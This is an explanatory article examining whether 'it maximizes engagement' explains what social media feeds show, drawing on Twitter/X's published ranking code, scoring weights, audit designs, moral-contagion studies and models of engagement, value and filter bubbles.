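# Does "It Maximizes Engagement" Explain What Social Media Feeds Do?

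## How feed ranking works and what it means to explain it by its objective

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts users see when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Early feeds mostly showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most large platforms now choose and order posts separately for each user. Instagram and Twitter made this change in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

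Feeds rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded user actions on a post, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking or watching. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that platforms settled on engagement because it gives immediate feedback on every post. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether users are happy and come back, but nobody has a good way to connect showing one post to one user with those results months later.

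Many people therefore explain what feeds do by citing this goal. They say, for example, that X shows a lot of political anger because the system maximizes engagement and anger is engaging. This is an explanation by objective, which explains or predicts what a system does from the goal its designers optimized it for, without tracing its internal workings. Whether such explanations are correct for feeds is an empirical question, and asking it properly requires some knowledge of how the ranking works.

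### A feed request, step by step

Outsiders know more about Twitter's ranking than about most other platforms' because the company published much of its code in March 2023. In a blog post, Twitter's engineers described how the system assembled the For You feed, which is the ranked one. Users were writing roughly 500 million posts a day. When someone opened the feed, the system first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts to rank. On average, half came from accounts the user followed. A model called Real Graph estimated how likely the user was to interact with each of these accounts, and the system included more posts from accounts with higher estimates. The other half came from accounts the user did not follow. Some of these posts had drawn reactions from people the user followed or from people with similar tastes. The system found others by comparing interests. For example, SimClusters placed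 users and posts in 145,000 communities, from small groups of friends to pop-culture audiences of hundreds of millions, so it could find posts that were popular in the user's own communities.

A light ranker did a rough first sort using logistic regression, a simple statistical model that outputs a probability. It needed so little computation that it could run on far more posts than the main model could handle. Twitter admitted that nobody had retrained it for several years. The company describes this sort as part of gathering the 1,500, while Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt the system for a simulation in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, place it just afterwards.

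The heavy ranker came next. It was a neural network with about 48 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It took in thousands of facts about the user, the author, the post and their past interactions, and for each candidate it put out ten probabilities. Brigadir and Boykis, in *Awesome Twitter Algo*, an annotated guide to the release, list what it predicted:

- that the user would like, repost or reply to the post
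- that the user would reply and the author would then respond to the reply
- that the user would open the conversation and like or reply to something there, or stay for two minutes
- that the user would open the author's profile and like or reply to a post
- that the user would watch at least half of a video
- that the user would ask to see less of this, mute or block the author, or report the post

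Brigadir and Boykis also observe that most of the inputs were social signals, such as who had interacted with whom, and few described what a post contained. If angry posts did well under this system, it was most likely because of how earlier readers reacted to them.

A scoring rule then combined the predicted actions into one number for each candidate, and the system ranked the candidates by that number. Next, it dropped posts from accounts the user had blocked or muted, broke up runs of posts by the same author, and mixed in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. The whole process ran about five billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average.

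Later versions of X's ranking system are larger but have much the same design. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found about 1,700 candidate posts and 15 predicted actions in the code that X released in 2025. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the 2026 code, counts about sixty predictions. Similarly, a leaked TikTok formula, which Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) reproduce in *Choosing the Right Weights*, adds up weighted predictions for likes, comments, plays and playing time.

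### The scoring rule

The calculation at the centre of all this is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that this viewer takes action $k$ on the post, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much that action counts. For the 2023 system, Li and Gao give weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. This table shows invented probabilities for three candidates that reach the heavy ranker, leaving out the other seven predictions.

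| Candidate post | Like (weight 0.5) | Repost (weight 1) | Reply (weight 13.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.178 |
| A news report | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.072 |
| An attack on the other party | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.445 |

The photo scores 0.100 + 0.010 + 0.0675 = 0.1775, and the attack scores 0.020 + 0.020 + 0.405 = 0.445. The attack goes to the top of the feed with two and a half times the photo's score, even though the viewer is five times as likely to like the photo. Nine-tenths of the attack's score comes from a 3% chance that the viewer will reply to it. Because the terms are added together, a high value for one action can make up for low values for the others at a fixed rate. Li and Gao call this property "engagement fungibility". With these weights, one percentage point of reply probability adds as much to the score as 27 points of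 like probability.

The order is sensitive to the weights. If the weight on replies fell below 2.8, the photo would lead, even if every prediction stayed the same. Some weights are negative. The first list that Twitter published, as Brigadir and Boykis record it, put −74 on the chance that a viewer mutes or blocks the author or asks to see less, and −369 on the chance of a report. If our viewer has a 0.4% chance of muting whoever posted the attack, that post's score drops by 0.296 to 0.149, behind the photo. Even with only three posts, predicting which one ranks first requires knowing the weights and something about how this viewer behaves, as well as that the system "maximizes engagement."

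The weights multiply probabilities for one viewer. People often misread them as points that a post collects, but a post with ten thousand replies does not earn 135,000 points. Replies are rare and would hardly affect the order if their weight were small, so a weight of 13.5 for replies and 0.5 for likes doesn't mean that the company values a reply 27 times as much as a like. Narayanan, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that doubling a post's score may raise its reach by less than double or by more, because reach depends on how users react and on how the ranking then responds to their reactions.

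### Five things called "the objective"

When someone says that a feed maximizes engagement, the "objective" could be at least five different things. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar complaint about the phrase "platforms maximize X" and distinguish four levels of goal, from company-wide targets down to the terms of the ranking formula. A slightly different division is more useful for explaining feeds, because it separates the formula from the model that supplies its inputs and from the rules that override it.

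The company's aim is something like revenue or the number of people who use the app each day, and engagement is at most a means to it. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while leadership cares most about long-run retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, and would generally give up much engagement for a small gain in retention. Twitter's publicly stated aim was "unregretted user minutes", but Brigadir and Boykis could not find out how the company measured them.

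The metric a team uses to decide which changes to launch also shapes the feed. Before changing the ranking, the team typically runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random group of users for a week or two and comparing their clicks, views or other measures with everyone else's. Over many such decisions, choosing changes by this metric can move the feed towards outcomes that aren't in the ranking formula.

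The scoring rule is the objective in the most literal sense, since the system sorts posts by $S$, but people write that rule. Milli, Pierson and Garg report that employees usually choose the weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. Li and Gao distinguish between forecasting how a user will react and deciding what each reaction is worth, which is a judgement by the platform.

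Fourth, the heavy ranker has a training loss, the measure of error that its training reduces. Twitter wrote that it trained the network continuously "to optimize for positive engagement", but this wording conflates predicting engagement with favoring it. A model that predicts probabilities learns by comparing its predictions with what users did. If 3% of similar viewers reply to similar posts, the best prediction is 0.03, whether the scoring rule gives replies a weight of 13.5 or zero. Training does not reward the network for provoking replies. The preference for posts that attract replies enters later, when the scoring rule applies its weights to the predictions. However, the training data record how people reacted to posts that earlier rankings showed them, so the weights do influence the predictor indirectly over time.

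The last part of the system is a set of rules outside the score. One line in the 2023 code multiplies a post's score by 0.625 if the same author already has a post in that batch, and by 0.4375 if the author has two. Another multiplies it by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. The rules also include hand-set boosts and demotions, and filters that X says serve legal compliance, product quality, user trust and the protection of revenue. Narayanan thinks the code that calculates engagement may be only a small fraction of the total, but he still considers it the core logic.

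"It maximizes engagement" is close to literally true of the scoring rule, provided the negative terms are counted, but false of the training loss. It may be roughly true of the company's aim and the launch metric, or true in some years and on some teams. The rules outside the score often work against maximizing engagement. A feed can contain many hostile posts because of something at any of these levels, and a change that fixes the problem at one level may do nothing at another.

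### What a fair test needs

The explanation of political anger on X has two premises. The first is that the system ranks posts by the chance that a viewer will reply, repost and so on. The second is that people are more likely to respond in these ways to angry political posts. The conclusion that angry political posts rise in the feed requires both, and the second is a claim about people that doesn't follow from the system's objective. Explaining a feed this way is attractive partly because nobody needs to understand 48 million parameters if the goal and the users' habits are enough. Narayanan argues that the habits matter more than the code. He writes that two models with different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than two models with the same algorithm trained on different data.

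"It maximizes engagement" is easy to abuse as an explanation because it can be made to fit any feed after the fact. Whether a feed fills up with insults or puppies, someone can look at it and conclude that those posts must have been engaging. A fair test therefore starts from a prediction that the researchers fixed before they looked at the feed.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, registered five hypotheses about Twitter's ranked feed in advance. Three were that it would show posts that were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than a chronological feed would. The fourth was that readers would feel worse about those opponents. The fifth concerned mood and was based on the launch metric rather than the scoring rule. Platforms use A/B tests to find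 the ranking that keeps users coming back, and pleasant feelings presumably bring people back, so readers of the ranked feed should feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious. The results supported every hypothesis but this one, as readers reported more of all four emotions. This could mean that the scoring rule is a better guide to content than the launch metric, or that the assumption about pleasant feelings was wrong; the study can't separate the two. Reasoning from "the objective" had led to predictions in different directions, and we can say that one of them failed only because they were registered in advance.

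A test also needs a rival explanation that makes a different prediction. The most obvious rival is that users get what they chose. Many studies have found that emotional posts receive more engagement, but Milli and colleagues point out that this could simply reflect people's decisions to follow emotional accounts. If following explains everything, a user's ranked feed should be no angrier than a plain list of recent posts from the accounts that user follows. Another version of this explanation is that the ranked feed is angrier because users want the angriest posts from the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them. In that case, a feed built from what users say they want should be about as angry as the ranked one. If the cause is instead a rule outside the score, the anger should persist when the score's weights change.

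### How the baseline changes the answer

Each of these comparisons needs a baseline, a second set of posts to compare with the ranked feed. Amplification is how much more often a kind of post appears in the ranked feed than in a stated baseline. The baseline must be stated because the amplification depends on which one is used, as another example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 20% of the posts in a user's ranked feed are hostile, compared with 10% in a chronological feed from the accounts the user follows. Amplification is then 20/10, or 2. If the baseline is instead the 1,500 candidate posts, 16% of which are hostile, amplification for the same ranked feed is 1.25. If the baseline is a feed of posts the user says they want, 8% of which are hostile, it is 2.5. In this example, 6 of the 10 percentage points of increase over the chronological feed arose while the system was gathering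 candidates, before the heavy ranker had scored anything. A study that used only the chronological baseline might attribute the whole increase to the weights. Outsiders normally can't see the candidate pool, so they can't use it as a baseline.

The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows recent posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Several platforms offer one, so it is a real alternative, and it holds constant the user's choice of whom to follow. But it isn't a neutral sample of what those accounts offer, because an account that posts forty times a day takes up forty times as much space as one that posts once. It also leaves out recommendations from accounts the user doesn't follow, which made up half of Twitter's candidates in 2023. And comparing it with a ranked feed doesn't show whether users would have picked the same posts as the ranking did if they could choose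 post by post.

To address that last question, Milli and colleagues built a second comparison feed. They asked each participant, for every post collected, whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, and built the feed from the highest-scoring posts. Such answers are called stated preferences, as opposed to revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people engage with. The feed was limited to posts that Twitter's ranking or chronological order had already selected.

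Comparisons with a chronological feed also measure the whole ranking system, including parts unrelated to engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe two examples. When researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. At Twitter, users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. The ranked feeds in both cases also contained terms for quality, which may have reduced this content, so the results don't show that ranking by engagement protects people from it. Similarly, when a ranked feed looks worse than a chronological one, its quality terms may be hiding some of the harm done by its engagement terms.

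### Ways of studying a feed

An audit is a study, by outsiders or insiders, that measures what a ranking system shows. Auditors who try to do this by reading the code soon find that parts are missing. Twitter's 2023 formula was not in the code, because the company changed the weights often and kept them separately, though it did publish them in another file. It could not release the trained models without exposing users' data. X's 2025 release runs to roughly 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer traced a post's path backwards from the screen through the parts that actually run, and found 13 places where the running code depends on something X withheld. One of these is the ranking weights. The release contains thirty, all set to a default of zero, and the real values are elsewhere, so a reader can learn which actions the system predicts but not which ones it rewards.

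Most audits look at outputs instead. Bekavac and Mayer object that such methods can show how a system behaves but not why. This seems right for studies that only observe, but it is too strong for experiments, because a researcher who changes one component at random and leaves the rest alone learns something about why. The main designs differ in how much they let the researcher change and in how real the users are.

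Automated accounts, or sock puppets, give the researcher complete control over the user. Older ones followed scripts and behaved rather mechanically. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had language models run 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. They wrote 14 personas from census and political survey data and gave each persona 80 accounts, which shared the same instructions but differed in the age, gender or location that X could see. Because the accounts' behaviour is the same, any difference between their feeds must come from X's response to these labels. A study of real people cannot isolate that response, because a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old also behave differently. On average the labels made almost no difference, though for particular personas they moved content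 in one direction or the other about twice as often as would happen by chance. The study's main weakness is realism, because the agents could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on, but never wrote replies themselves. If replies still carried the heavy weight they had in the 2023 formula, X's models had little data from these accounts on the action that counted most.

Comparing two feeds for the same real user solves that problem but gives up the control. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It recorded the first ten posts of each participant's ranked feed behind an overlay that hid them, while the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the posts in random order without being told which feed each came from. Each user served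 as their own comparison, and the ranking reflected years of their real history. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar study of 715 X users, in which researchers scored both feeds against each user's own answers to a questionnaire on 19 basic values. A paired design can show that two feeds differ on a given day and how people feel when they read the posts, but not how months with one feed rather than the other would affect them.

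That requires researchers to assign people to feeds and wait, which the companies are best placed to do. Morosini and colleagues rate experiments run by platforms as the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but note that they are rare and depend on the company's willingness. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, longer than any outsider could manage. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even these experiments measure effects on the viewers in the test and not on the people who write the posts. If a small fraction of users get a chronological feed, authors keep writing for the ranking that everyone else gets. Such an experiment could find that ranking makes little difference to readers even if it had changed what everybody writes.

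A browser extension can rearrange a feed as well as record it, which lets outsiders experiment on a live platform without the platform's permission. The team behind the Stanford study built a Chrome extension that re-ranks posts by the values a user has stated. If the researchers assign different versions to users at random, they can measure how a particular change in the order affects them. But an extension can only reorder or hide posts the platform has already delivered, so it can't add others from the candidate pool. It also has no effect on the phone app, where many people do most of their reading.

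In a custom-built feed, the researchers write the scoring rule themselves. Some platforms, including Bluesky, let outsiders publish feeds that any user can subscribe to. A team can also build its own small platform or simulate one, as Li and Gao did. This is the only outside method in which the weights are known exactly, and researchers can test the scoring rule by changing one weight while holding the rest fixed. The drawback is that such a feed is usually trained on far fewer reactions than X or TikTok has, so its predictions are cruder. If its engagement ranking appears harmless, that may only mean that it was poor at finding what people engage with.

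## The case that the engagement objective explains the effects

Each of these methods tests a prediction, usually one drawn from a broader version of the argument about political anger on X. If feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, and people engage more with posts that are emotional, moralizing or hostile to political opponents, then ranked feeds will contain more of these posts than users would see if their feeds depended only on whom they follow.

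An angry post can rise in the feed because readers react to it, just as a popular joke does, so nobody at the company has to want this result and no part of the system has to detect anger. The argument should therefore apply to any platform that ranks by engagement, whatever its models look like, provided that the second premise is true of its users.

Published code and leaked formulas support the first premise, although quality terms and rules outside the score complicate it. Most of the dispute is about the second premise and how much follows from it.

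### How much more engagement hostile posts get

The best-known evidence on moral language comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), by Brady, Wills and colleagues. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted the words in each that had both a moral and an emotional meaning, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Each additional "moral-emotional" word was associated with about 20% more retweets, an effect they called moral contagion. The effect was stronger among people on the same political side than between opposing sides.

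Mentioning political opponents seems to matter much more. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analyzed 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress on Facebook and Twitter. For each kind of word, they estimated how shares and retweets changed with every additional use:

| Kind of word | Change in shares and retweets per word |
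|---|---|
| Refers to the other political side | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Refers to the author's own side | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The effect of mentioning the other side was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. On Facebook, each word referring to the other side was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions and with more comments. The comments are especially relevant because a scoring rule like Twitter's gives replies far more weight than likes.

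However, the words in the first row are politicians' names and labels such as "leftist", which aren't necessarily hostile. When a liberal outlet reported that Trump had been impeached, the post counted as out-group language even though it was plain news. The angry reactions suggest that many of the posts did express or provoke hostility, but the researchers did not classify the posts. They checked whether a few famous names were responsible for the effect, and found an even larger effect, 91%, when they counted only labels.

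A more serious problem for the argument is that Facebook and Twitter were already ranking posts when the researchers collected these data. A post's share count depends on how many people saw it as well as how likely each of them was to share it, so posts about opponents may have collected more shares partly because the ranking showed them to more people. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how the algorithms contributed. The second premise is about engagement per view, and share counts will overstate the difference in that rate if the ranking already favored these posts.

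The pattern also varies with the topic and the timing. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* reports that negative wording predicted retweets of posts about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, while positive wording did not. But for tweets about COVID-19 research, *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets and that negative words made no difference. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* reports that hostility towards the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement with partisan accounts, but that solidarity overtook it in July 2024, immediately after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and again after Joe Biden ended his campaign.

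### The dispute over moral contagion

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, questioned how robust the 2017 result was. They first reproduced it on the original data, where each moral-emotional word went with 17% to 24% more retweets, depending on the topic. They then ran the same kind of analysis on six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words went with more retweets in only two, the ones about COVID-19 and the Mueller report. In the #MeToo tweets, each such word went with 9% fewer. The COVID-19 effect disappeared when the researchers added the original study's control variables, such as the tweeter's number of followers.

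They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", in which the letters X, Y and Z make people retweet. A higher count of these letters predicted more retweets in four of the six collections, and the count was a better predictor than the number of moral-emotional words in five. A correlation in a large set of tweets, even one that turns up in several sets, is therefore weak evidence that the words cause the sharing, though moral contagion could still be real.

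Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, replied with a much larger, preregistered replication. Among 849,266 messages, each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. They also pooled 27 studies by five independent labs, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The original estimate of 20% was probably too high, but these results make it hard to argue that there is no association on average.

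The replication can't establish causation, since a spurious correlation can also replicate. Brady and Van Bavel provided better evidence of causation in five experiments with 2,498 participants, which found that including moral-emotional expressions in political messages made people more inclined to share them. They measured intentions rather than actual sharing, so the size of the effect on a real platform remains uncertain.

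The causal question matters less for explaining feeds than for psychology, though. Feeds rank posts by predictions, which can use any stable pattern. If tweets with many X's reliably got more replies, they would rank higher, whatever the reason. But the argument needs the pattern to be stable, so the #MeToo result is a bigger problem for it than the absurdity of XYZ contagion. If the effect changes sign between topics, "it maximizes engagement" predicts more moral outrage in some conversations and less in others.

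*The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) proposes that people respond this way because moral and emotional posts catch their attention and sharing them affirms their group identity, and that the platform's design amplifies both tendencies. *Algorithm-Mediated Social Learning in Online Social Networks* (Brady, Jackson, Lindström and Crockett, 2023) develops a related theory, in which people are biased towards learning from prestigious individuals and members of their own group, and towards moral and emotional information. These biases generally served people well in small communities, where such information was often worth having. Ranking by engagement supplies much more of it because people react to it, whether or not it is accurate or typical of what others think. The theory gives a reason to expect that people will engage with posts that don't serve them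 well, but the paper offers it as a framework for research and does not test it.

### From a modest effect to a different feed

A 12% or 67% difference in engagement could change a feed a little or a lot. The effect depends partly on how few of the candidate posts the user reads, because selecting only the top of a long list magnifies small differences.

Suppose that 10% of a user's 1,500 candidate posts are attacks on the other party, and that the user reads the 30 posts with the highest scores. Suppose also that the natural logarithm of the scores follows a bell curve with an SD of 1, so a post one SD above average scores 2.7 times as high as a typical one. Attacks will then make up about 26% of what the user reads if they score 67% higher than otherwise similar posts, and about 13% if they score 12% higher.

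These results depend on how much other factors affect engagement. If the SD is 2 instead of 1, because users care a great deal about who posted something or how funny it is, then an advantage of 67% raises the share of attacks only from 10% to 17%. So the premises imply more hostile posts at the top of the feed, but the increase could be anything from barely noticeable to very large. Predicting its size requires measurements of users as well as knowledge of the objective.

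### Engagement without value

Engagement can fail to reveal what users want, even when a platform aims to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a model. It compares such a platform to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps eating them. The guest might love the chips, or might wish the host would take them away. The model challenges a defender of the platforms who accepts all of the above but treats engagement as a revealed preference, replying that users are getting what they want because nobody forced them to engage.

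In the model, a user looks at posts one after another and has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Only the reflective self's judgement counts as the user's welfare. While the reflective self is interested, each post is worth $v$ to it on average. After each post, it stays interested with probability $q$; otherwise it gets nothing from further posts that session. Each post also takes time the user could have spent on something else worth $W$.

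A post appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$. When it does, the user automatically moves on to the next post, even if the reflective self would rather stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness".

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts while the reflective self is interested, which is $1/(1-q)$ posts on average, and each of these posts brings a net gain of $v - W$. In the second, the user would like to leave but keeps going until a post fails to tempt the impulsive self. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, each at a cost of $W$. Adding the phases together gives

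$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected value to the user} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Raising $p$ makes the session longer and its value lower. If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The next table shows the results for $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
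|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that selects for longer sessions will see sessions lengthen steadily down the first four rows. The longest possible session is 20 posts, at $p \approx 0.91$, where the user gets no net value from visiting. If $p$ rises any further, the user suddenly quits. The company could also have reached 20 posts by improving the content so that $q$ rose to 0.95 while $p$ stayed at zero, and the user's value would then have been 20. An A/B test that measures only session length can't distinguish these two cases.

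More moreish content can be better for users in this model, because the posts that tempt people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that $v = 2 + 0.4p$. The user's value then rises from 10 to a maximum of 11 at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at about $p = 0.93$. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value over only part of this range.

The model shows that engagement can rise while value falls, but not that this happens on any actual platform. It also doesn't include politics, so applying it to outrage requires the added assumption that hostile posts have high $p$ and low $v$. Rathje and colleagues offer some support for this, citing evidence that people say they don't want political leaders to express hostility towards the other party, although posts about opponents get the most engagement. The model also assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth, which is why they eventually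 leave. Real users who underestimate how long they will scroll might keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off, and the company would then never be warned by their leaving.

### How likes and shares can crowd out accurate news

The user in that model is harmed only by their own impulses. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) instead studied a problem in which some users' likes and shares change what everyone else sees.

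In their model, people want to know a fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, which we can picture as a point on a line. Each reader starts with an imperfect impression of it. These impressions form a bell curve around the truth, and so do the positions of the available news items. Readers arrive one at a time and see the items in ranked order. They can tell from a headline which side an item is on, but they learn its exact position only by clicking. Most readers prefer items from their own side, and readers are more likely to click on items near the top.

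After clicking, a reader may like or share the item, but only if it is within half an SD of the reader's own view and the reader is an active type. Readers with more extreme views are more likely to be active. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability of being active is about 12% for a reader half an SD from the middle, 39% at one SD and 86% at two.

A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further $\eta$, which is the weight that the platform chooses. The next reader sees the items in order of popularity. After many readers, the clicks on items at position $y$ are roughly proportional to

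$$(1 + \eta\,\mu(y))\,f(y)$$

where $f(y)$ describes how common such items are and $\mu(y)$ how many likes and shares they attract from the readers who click on them. When $\eta$ is zero, the pattern of clicks has the same shape as the supply of news, with most clicks going to items near the truth. As $\eta$ grows, $\mu(y)$ matters more, and it is highest away from the middle because that is where the active readers are. Items liked by readers at the extremes move up, other readers click on them because they are near the top, and clicks pile up on both sides of the truth.

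When Germano and colleagues raised the weight $\eta$ from 0 to 100 in simulations, the average distance between the truth and what people read rose from 2.4 to 3.6, and the distance between what left-side and right-side readers clicked on rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that cares only about engagement would choose a high $\eta$. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) presents a similar model with parameters taken from experiments with people.

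The result depends heavily on who likes posts. If moderate readers are just as likely to be active as extreme ones, most likes come from people whose views are near the truth, because most people's are. Raising $\eta$ then still increases engagement but reduces misinformation and polarization. Germano and colleagues think the two cases correspond to different kinds of news. They cite a 2015 study by Bakshy and colleagues of more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which shares of political and world news were concentrated at the ideological extremes, but shares of sports and entertainment were not. The same objective can therefore make what people read more accurate on one topic and less accurate on another.

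In the model, the truth also lies in the middle of people's opinions, which closely links extremism to error. On a question where the typical opinion is far from the truth, pushing readers away from the middle could bring some of them closer to it. The model's ranking is simpler than a real one because everyone sees the same order. A system like X's predicts each viewer's own actions, so extreme posts should get low scores for a moderate who never likes them. Many of the system's inputs record other people's reactions, so extreme users probably still affect what moderates see, but perhaps less than in the model.

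### Does the objective predict filter bubbles?

The idea of the filter bubble, a feed narrowed by personalization to views the user already holds, comes from the activist Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser, who is on the political left, noticed that posts by his conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed. He had been clicking more often on links from his liberal friends, and Facebook's system had adjusted to his clicks. He predicted that personalization would leave people with separate sets of information that they had not knowingly chosen and that seldom included opposing views.

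Pariser's story depends on the premise that he clicked more on posts he agreed with, which the engagement objective alone doesn't imply. Ranking by engagement will narrow a user's feed if they engage most with posts they agree with, but widen it if they engage most with posts they want to argue with.

The weights can decide whether a feed fills with posts from a user's own side or from the other side. Imagine a user who has a 10% chance of liking a typical post from their own side and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. For a post from the other side, the chance of each is 1%. With Twitter's 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, the post from their own side scores 0.077 and the one from the other side scores 0.140, so the feed fills with opponents. If the platform counted only likes, the post from their own side would score ten times as high as the other, and the feed would become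 a filter bubble while still maximizing engagement.

Germano and colleagues get Pariser's result when they add personalization to their model. They give left-side and right-side readers separate rankings, in which clicks from the other side count less. This raises engagement and polarization, with little effect on misinformation. But they had already assumed that most readers prefer to click on news from their own side. If most preferred the other side's news, separate rankings could show them more of it.

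Filter bubbles and hostility also may not go together. They can when someone's feed consists of allies attacking the other party, which fits the finding that moral language spreads best within a political camp. But if much of the hostility comes from opponents whose posts provoke replies, more hostility means a less narrow feed. Data from a platform could then confirm one of the two predictions and refute the other without any change in the platform's objective.

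Explaining a drift to extremes requires another premise. If people engage most with posts close to their own views, personalization should keep a feed near those views. For the feed to drift, either users must engage most with posts somewhat more extreme than what they are used to, or the reactions of more extreme users must affect what everyone else sees. The drift would be stronger if the feed also changed users' views over time.

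### Predictions to test

With these added premises, the explanation makes five predictions:

1. **More hostile content.** A ranked feed should contain more emotional, moralizing and hostile political posts than a chronological feed from the same accounts. If the scoring rule is responsible, lowering the weights on the actions that hostile posts attract should reduce the difference.

2. **Narrower feeds.** A ranked feed should show fewer opposing views than the chronological baseline, provided that people engage most with posts they agree with. On a platform that gives replies a heavy weight, the prediction may be the opposite, so researchers need to measure what users engage with before they look at the feed.

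3. **Drift to extremes.** As a user keeps reacting to recommendations, the feed should move towards more extreme posts than the ones it started with. A feed that settles near the user's existing views would count against this, even if it were very narrow.

4. **A gap between engagement and value.** The posts that get the most engagement should not be the ones that users say they want to see. In particular, hostile posts should rank higher by predicted engagement than by stated preference. If the two orders agree, then users are getting what they want, and the model of the two selves doesn't describe them.

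5. **Lower engagement after a change.** If the ranking is already good at finding what people engage with, showing them less hostile content should reduce engagement, at least at first. Over a longer period, the model of the two selves allows the opposite, because users who get more value from their visits have less reason to quit.

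## The case for users' choices, design details and network dynamics

A feed could match several of these predictions even if the engagement objective had little to do with it. Users may seek out partisan and extreme posts, so that the ranking only gives them what they already wanted. The outcome may depend on particular weights, filters and prediction errors, which the word "engagement" doesn't cover. Or following and reposting may produce the same patterns on a platform that doesn't rank by engagement. Much of the evidence cited for one of these explanations also fits the others, so it matters what each predicts when someone changes only one part of the system.

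### What users go looking for

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review of research on false and extremist content, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate blames algorithms too much and neglects audience demand. Part of their evidence is that a small minority does most of the viewing. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, and the fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits to a list of 490 untrustworthy sites. Many people who watch extremist YouTube channels subscribe to them or reach them through links from other sites.

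These figures are evidence against the idea that ranking pushes extreme material on everyone. They are still consistent with the argument about engagement, because a system that predicts each viewer's actions would also send extreme posts mainly to the people who click on them.

The case of Parler, a far-right social media site, is more informative. Parler went offline when other companies cut it off after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Budak and colleagues report that this had no discernible effect on how much fringe content people consumed overall, because they moved to similar sites. The demand clearly didn't depend on one platform. But we can't tell from this episode where the demand came from, and some of these users may have acquired their tastes from earlier feeds. The review acknowledges that feedback loops make it hard to separate the effects of demand from those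 of algorithms.

Sharing and reading are both users' choices, and the platform decides which of them its ranking rewards. Budak and colleagues warn against treating shares as a measure of what people read. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to "fake news" websites, compared with 2.5% in representative data. Critics who rely on share counts will therefore overstate how much false news people see. But a ranking that weights shares heavily would favor the kind of link that people share in public over the kind they read in private.

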